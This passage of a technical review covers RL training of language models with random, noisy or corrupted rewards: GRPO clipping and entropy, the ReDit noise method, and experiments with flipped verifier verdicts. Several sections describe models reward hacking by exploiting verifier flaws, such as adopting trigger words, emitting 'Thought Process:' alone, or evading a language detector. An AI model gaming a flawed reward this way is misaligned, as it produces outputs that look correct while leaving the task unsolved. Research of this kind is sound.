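Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip experiment and disputed both the clipping and the memorisation explanations.

GRPO's normalised rewards are symmetric. If every 1 in a group becomes a 0 and every 0 becomes a 1, all the advantages change sign. When each reward is a fair coin flip, the reversed group is exactly as likely as the original, so each advantage averages to zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore cannot create a bias here by itself.

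Chen and colleagues then put a bound on the effect of clipping at the upper limit, which affected about 0.1% of tokens in their runs. With that rate and their other settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the change due to clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound cannot show whether clipping matters, because it compares sizes and ignores signs. The unclipped part is as likely to be positive as negative, so it largely cancels over many outputs, while a bias adds up. If each output contributed random noise of size 17 and a bias of size 1, the accumulated bias would match the accumulated noise after 17² = 289 outputs, and training uses many thousands. But the actual bias could be far smaller than the bound allows.

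The theory and experiments on entropy are more informative. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different outputs, and is zero if the policy always gives the same one. Chen and colleagues prove that small random updates without clipping can change entropy in either direction. With two actions, entropy falls on average if the more likely action has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is higher. Clipping adds a term that can lower entropy. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

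This agrees with the rise in token probabilities that Shao and colleagues saw, but the accuracy results do not agree. Chen and colleagues used almost the same settings, with different software and a different prompt, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

They also tested other models:

- **R1-Distill-Llama-8B**, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved with clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the gradients became extremely large at around step 150.
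- **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** did not make similar gains, even with clipping.
- **QwQ-32B**, a larger reasoning model, improved early in training on past AIME problems, as did R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy moved up and down with little overall progress.

### Why stronger models might gain more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose 8 of 16 outputs are correct. With correct rewards, the correct outputs' rewards minus the group average add up to 8 × 0.5 = 4. With coin-flip rewards, this sum averages zero, a drop of 4. If 14 outputs are correct, the sum with correct rewards is only 14 × 0.125 = 1.75, so the average drop is smaller.

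The sum also varies less for the stronger model, with a standard deviation of 0.66 instead of 1. This could explain why stronger models had smoother accuracy curves, but not why they improved. Both models lose all the signal that correct rewards would provide, so the average push towards correct outputs is zero. The stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain from correct rewards.

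### Which disputes this settles

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that accuracy can rise without clipping and while entropy is rising, so neither clipping nor lower entropy is necessary for these gains. The experiments also suggest that memorisation is not enough to produce them, since the smaller Qwen model may have seen the test problems too but did not make similar gains.

They do not show that the gains are independent of memorisation. According to the paper, both the Llama model underlying R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the teacher model used to distill it show signs of exposure to MATH-500. The role of clipping is also disputed. Shao and colleagues still present it as the explanation in a February 2026 revision, but Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

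Later work suggests that the results depend heavily on the starting model and the prompt. *Mirage or Method?* links such effects to how often a model can already solve a task when given several attempts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with coin-flip rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

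The improvement without clipping still needs an explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may perform so poorly with its default prompt that many random changes help, as the placeholder text did. Researchers could test this by adding random changes of the same size directly to the parameters.

None of these results contradicts the theorem, which covers the expected gradient of REINFORCE. But they show that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a reward is informative. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

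### Adding noise to correct rewards

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to rewards that are already accurate and take only a few values, such as 0 and 1. Before GRPO computes the advantages, *ReDit* adds a random number to each reward, drawn either uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 or from a normal distribution with σ of about 0.03.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, it gives accuracy for the model's image version instead. The last column gives accuracy with normally distributed noise.

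| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.91% | 89.07% | 90.76% |
| MATH | 39% | 48.01% | 52.55% |
| Geometry3K | 40.43% | 43.10% | 44.67% |

Training for 1,000 steps with noise gave better results than training for 9,000 steps without it. Llama and Mistral models also learned GSM8K faster with noise. A noise range of ±0.01 had little effect, while a range of ±0.5 could make results worse.

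The noise affects groups whose rewards are all equal the most, because it breaks the ties and GRPO then magnifies the differences. If four answers are all correct and the noise is 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04, their advantages are about 1.1, −0.4, 0.7 and −1.5. GRPO therefore makes two of the correct answers more likely and two less likely, at random.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, the same noise has almost no effect. At 50% success, it raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.5 to about 0.501. ReDit is therefore close to ordinary GRPO plus training on random rewards in the groups where all rewards are equal. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from ReDit when a reward model gave continuous scores, which are rarely exactly equal.

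### Whether ReDit contradicts the theorem

The theorem concerns only the expected gradient, so noise could still speed up learning. Extra variance can sometimes help, for example by moving a policy off a plateau. GRPO also uses clipping, so updates from random rewards may not average to zero. They could then strengthen behaviors the model already has, as Shao and colleagues propose for coin-flip rewards.

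Wei and colleagues prove a version of the theorem and explain the speed-up with an earlier result, in which the minimum training time falls as rewards vary more between outputs. They add the noise variance to this variation, but the noise does not depend on the output, so it does not help distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Even on their reasoning, the effect would be tiny for a prompt with a 50% success rate. The variance would rise from 0.25 to about 0.251, which would lower the minimum time by about 0.1%. A lower minimum also does not mean that training becomes faster.

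Breaking ties does not fully explain the results either. Noise also raised the GSM8K accuracy of Dr. GRPO from 86.13% to 87.69%. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so the noise produces advantages of only about 0.03 in a group with equal rewards, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split group.

Chance could account for some of the smaller gains. The paper's main tables give one accuracy per setting, and each GSM8K accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points because the test set has 1,319 problems. The gain of 4.5 points on MATH is harder to attribute to chance, and the improvements appeared across several models and algorithms.

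Wei and colleagues also found that adding noise worked better than discarding groups with equal rewards. If the random updates from those groups only added variance, discarding the groups should have worked at least as well. A direct test would add noise only to groups with equal rewards in one set of runs and only to the remaining groups in another, with several seeds for each.

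## Language-model experiments with random and systematic reward errors

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models using an accurate verifier whose rewards they deliberately corrupted. They know which rewards are wrong and can score the trained model with the uncorrupted verifier, so they can measure how each kind of error affects training.

These experiments test results related to the zero-mean noise theorem rather than the theorem itself, because errors in a 0/1 reward do not average to zero for each output. Random flips scale the expected gradient by the retention factor J and otherwise act like zero-mean noise. For REINFORCE, flipping 40% of verdicts at random (J = 0.2) has the same effect as adding zero-mean noise with σ of about 2.4 and cutting the learning rate to a fifth. Systematic errors are not equivalent to any such combination of zero-mean noise and a lower learning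 rate.

### Learning above and below J = 0

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for about 10,000 problems. Unit tests decided whether each program was right, and the researchers then flipped verdicts at random. They used GRPO with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty, stopped after 1,410 steps, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems. These are the averages after training:

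| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large, given that a J of 0.3 added only 2 to 3 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written answers that exceeded the length limit. Such answers receive a reward of 0 regardless of their content, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

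Their theory predicts that when J is positive, noise delays learning without changing where it ends. All the noisy runs ended lower, but a delay could also explain this because the runs stopped after a fixed number of steps. If every problem started with a 12.8% success rate, the expected first GRPO update at J = 0.7 would be 61% of its size with exact rewards. At J = 0.3, it would be 33% with only false negatives and 27% with only false positives. The actual gains were 73%, 40% and 23% of the gain with exact rewards, respectively, close to these predictions.

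At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. One reason is that most outputs were wrong. At a success rate of 12.8%, a 70% false-positive rate corrupts 61% of all rewards, while a 70% false-negative rate corrupts only 9%.

The relative harm of false positives and false negatives should change as the model improves. According to the theory, the error rate on a prompt eventually falls as 1/t² after t steps if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if there are some. Rad and colleagues cite their results at J = 0.3 as support for these rates, but the rates imply the opposite, that false positives do less harm than false negatives late in training.

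The rates also imply that the delay grows as the target error rate falls. With the J = 0.7 verifier in the table, reducing the error rate on a prompt to 1% takes about twice as many steps as with exact rewards, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 21 times as many.

### Flips on whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using PPO, with four outputs per question and no KL penalty. They flipped rewards for whole questions, so every right answer to a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1.

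With exact rewards, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

The theory predicts learning even at a 40% flip rate, because J is still 0.2. It is more surprising that accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. For a model that gets half its answers right, independent flips at this rate would multiply the number of rollouts needed for a given gradient precision by about 25. The run with exact rewards must have had far more precision than it needed.

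A second experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why. They gave a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "first, I need to", that appeared in a response, without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the improvement on this test therefore required almost no information about which answers were right.

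Lv and colleagues conclude that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning worth rewarding. The phrase experiment supports this, but the flipped-reward experiment does not, because a positive J is enough for learning even if wrong answers contain nothing worth rewarding.

### Flips on single outputs

Lv and colleagues did not test flips on single outputs, which they expected to slow training without much effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two using GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward is the share of tests a program passes, with a penalty for answers that lack a properly marked code block.

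They flipped test results with a probability of 10% in four ways. The table shows the average reward on 90 validation problems, scored with the accurate tests:

| What each flip changes | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All results for a problem | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all outputs | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
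| All tests, for one output | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one output | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Flips on single outputs lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, while flips shared by the whole group lowered it by less than 2. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for both models.

GRPO's normalisation can explain this. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of all its advantages, so with a flip probability of p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the original. If all the outputs are equally good, flipping their rewards doesn't change the update.

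Flipping the rewards of individual outputs breaks these ties. Suppose all eight programs for a problem are correct and each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped. Then 57% of such groups contain at least one flip. If exactly one reward is flipped, that correct program gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4. As with other noise that breaks ties, these updates only add variance, but they become more common as the model masters more problems.

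Both papers may therefore be right about their own algorithms. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a critic's prediction instead of with the rest of the group, so a single flipped reward does not have this effect.

Plesner and colleagues also tried higher rates of whole-group flips with Qwen3 8B. The average of two late scores stayed within 1 point of the exact-reward result up to a flip rate of 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. Performance fell substantially at 40%. There were so few runs that the true losses could be larger. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% confidence interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the learning came from the format penalty, which the flips did not affect.

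### Why some noisy runs ended lower

If random flips with a positive J only delay learning, noisy runs should eventually catch up. Several things could explain why they did not.

**Too few training steps** could explain the results of Rad and colleagues, whose gains roughly matched the predicted speeds. It could also explain some of the results in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic for 500 steps. When the verifier randomly rejected half of all right answers, OLMo3-7B ended at 80.0% instead of 93.5%. The learning rate fell towards zero over the run, so a delayed model had little chance to catch up. The explanation is weaker for Lv and colleagues, whose runs had levelled off. But their gap of 3.8 points could be partly due to chance, because each MATH-500 score has a standard error of about 2 points.

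With a KL penalty, reward flips lower the accuracy at which training settles, as explained earlier. This may have contributed to the losses that El Mansouri and colleagues found, although their penalty was small. A penalty cannot be the general explanation, because neither Rad and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues used one.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can partly explain why single-output flips did more harm in the MBPP experiments, but Egashira and colleagues found similar patterns with Dr. GRPO, which omits this step.

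Tolerance to flipped rewards varied by model. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B tolerated flips on 40% of questions, though it learned more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with flips on only 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. They attribute this to weaker reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues list Lv and colleagues' findings among several Qwen2.5 results that do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models.

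Instability may also have contributed. In the MBPP experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.658 with exact rewards but ended at 0.505, so its performance could fall even without noise. J describes only the average update, and large random steps can still make training fail, as they can in a bandit when the learning rate is too high. Repeating the Llama runs with a lower learning rate would test whether instability contributed.

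### Trigger words in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated the questions and their exact answers, so the researchers could measure true accuracy throughout. Each training step used 64 new questions with four outputs per question.

They then made the verifier accept or reject outputs by mistake, either at random or according to a rule. For example, one rule accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training:

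| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
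| Rejects right answers that do not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions when sampled at the temperature used in training. Egashira and colleagues describe the outcomes as delay, plateau and collapse. A delayed run learns more slowly but ends near the exact-reward result. A run that plateaus stops improving early, and one that collapses loses accuracy during training.

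The two trigger words had such different effects because the models used them in different kinds of answers. With "Certainly", the models began with the word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output.

Both trigger words spread because outputs containing them always earned the reward. If a model solves 20% of questions, an output without a trigger earns 0.2 on average, while one with a trigger earns 1. Once every output contains the trigger, they all earn 1, and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. The models were still solving many problems when "Certainly" reached every output, but by the time "python" did, they had stopped trying to calculate the answer.

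The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and with a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But the trigger does not harm a policy that never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with an accurate verifier.

### Why the starting error rate does not predict the outcome

Random flips have the same error rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error changes with the policy. If a verifier's only mistake is to accept a trigger word, J is one minus the false-positive rate. J can start close to 1 and fall to 0 as the policy uses the word more often, so a dangerous verifier could look almost perfect when tested on the untrained model's outputs.

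To find out what does predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it. They also calculated its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from an accurate verifier. A positive value means that these outputs are better than average. They give four examples:

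| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau. Among phrases associated with bad answers, the common ones led to collapse and the rarer ones did little harm. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

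Egashira and colleagues say that the rarer bad phrases disappeared because accurate rewards did not reinforce them. This explanation is incomplete, because the faulty verifier always rewarded outputs containing those phrases. Perhaps the model learned to solve the problems before it had sampled the phrases often enough to adopt them. As accuracy rises, outputs containing a bad phrase have a smaller advantage over ordinary outputs.

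A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can even produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one with versions that accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided versions accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models trained with them did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. A model that can only estimate the answer does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer if the range extends 10% to both sides but is 5% too high if it extends only upward.

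The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% training was nearly normal. A right answer still earned a reward every time, so a model that could solve the problems did better without the trigger.

Some triggers are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any output within a certain length range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Ranges around 300 tokens, close to the length the models' answers reached with an accurate verifier, did more damage.

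When the accurate verifier was used on one step in ten, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then rewarded every output equally, it had no further effect, and the models learned from the accurate steps.

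### Why false negatives did less harm

When a verifier wrongly rejects some correct answers, the model can still earn a reward only by being correct, so it learns to give correct answers in a form the verifier accepts. These rejections become rarer and J rises. False positives become more common and J falls, because the model earns more by producing them.

In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to every answer that a language detector classified as English, so nearly all correct answers earned 0 at first. Qwen3-1.7B-Base then began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B added repeated English words that caused the detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

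This depends on the model being able to avoid the error. If a verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions, the model cannot learn from them. Even avoidable false negatives can lower the final score when the number of training steps is fixed. OLMo3-7B, which had to adopt a formula marker, ended at 84.6% instead of 93.5%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar loss from naturally occurring errors. Correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

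Random false negatives lack this advantage, because a model cannot avoid them. For OLMo3-7B, randomly rejecting half of the right answers did more harm than randomly accepting half of the wrong ones. This is consistent with the late-stage rates of Rad and colleagues, because most of this model's answers were right by then. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accepting wrong answers did slightly more harm.

### A dispute over wrong labels

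Some experiments corrupt the answer key instead of the verdicts. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much when the labels were its own wrong answers as when they were correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that this result is invalid because many of the "wrong" labels were right.

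They first checked 20 labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in others the checker had failed to match an equivalent expression. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, then combined a symbolic checker with a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

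After retraining on the remaining wrong labels, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two groups of competition problems. The gap in the original experiment was 5 points, so the correct labels that were later removed may have hidden about 4 points of damage. This comparison is rough because the two papers did not use identical settings.

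The model still ended above its starting accuracy, even though correct answers received no reward. One likely reason is that every rewarded answer was in the required format. A model rewarded for format alone did as well or better. But when given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Using random integers as labels was worse still, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The model would rarely match such a label, but GRPO gives a rare match a large advantage. If one output in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of 3.9, and the other 15 get −0.3 each.

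Zhu and Kang also dispute the relevance of the random flips that Lv and colleagues used, because rule-based verifiers usually make the same mistake every time. Random errors that change each time a question appears average out over repeated visits, but repeated training on a label that stays wrong reinforces the mistake.

The flip experiments are still valid. Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different errors. Experiments with random flips apply to verifiers whose mistakes are unpredictable, while experiments with wrong labels based on a model's own answers apply to mistakes the model is likely to repeat.

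Whether reward errors are random or systematic also affects which remedies work. Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels, including Dr. GRPO and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which was not designed for this kind of error. None did much better than ordinary GRPO, and on MATH-500 all scored over 3 points lower than a model trained on correct labels.

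Zhu and Kang found that ordinary human mistakes in training data did similar damage. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

### Errors in real verifiers

Real verifiers can make both random and systematic errors, and their error rates change as the model's outputs change. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its reward peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising.

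The experiment does not show which of the smaller judge's errors caused the decline, because there was only one run per judge and each judge scored a different model's outputs. The decline looks like the result of a model exploiting false positives, and the smaller judge accepted more wrong programs.

Lv and colleagues tested reward models with different accuracies on open-ended questions. Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well with a 75% accurate reward model as with an 85% accurate one, but much worse with a 65% accurate one. The least accurate reward model's scores also varied much less, which could have weakened the training signal independently of its errors.

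In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find the same overall pattern as the controlled experiments. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study, a language-model judge tended to accept outputs that began like a solution, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

False positives can be fairly harmless if the model does not learn to exploit them. In another study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

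Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also found no studies of how verifier errors affect training on long tasks where a model acts as an agent.
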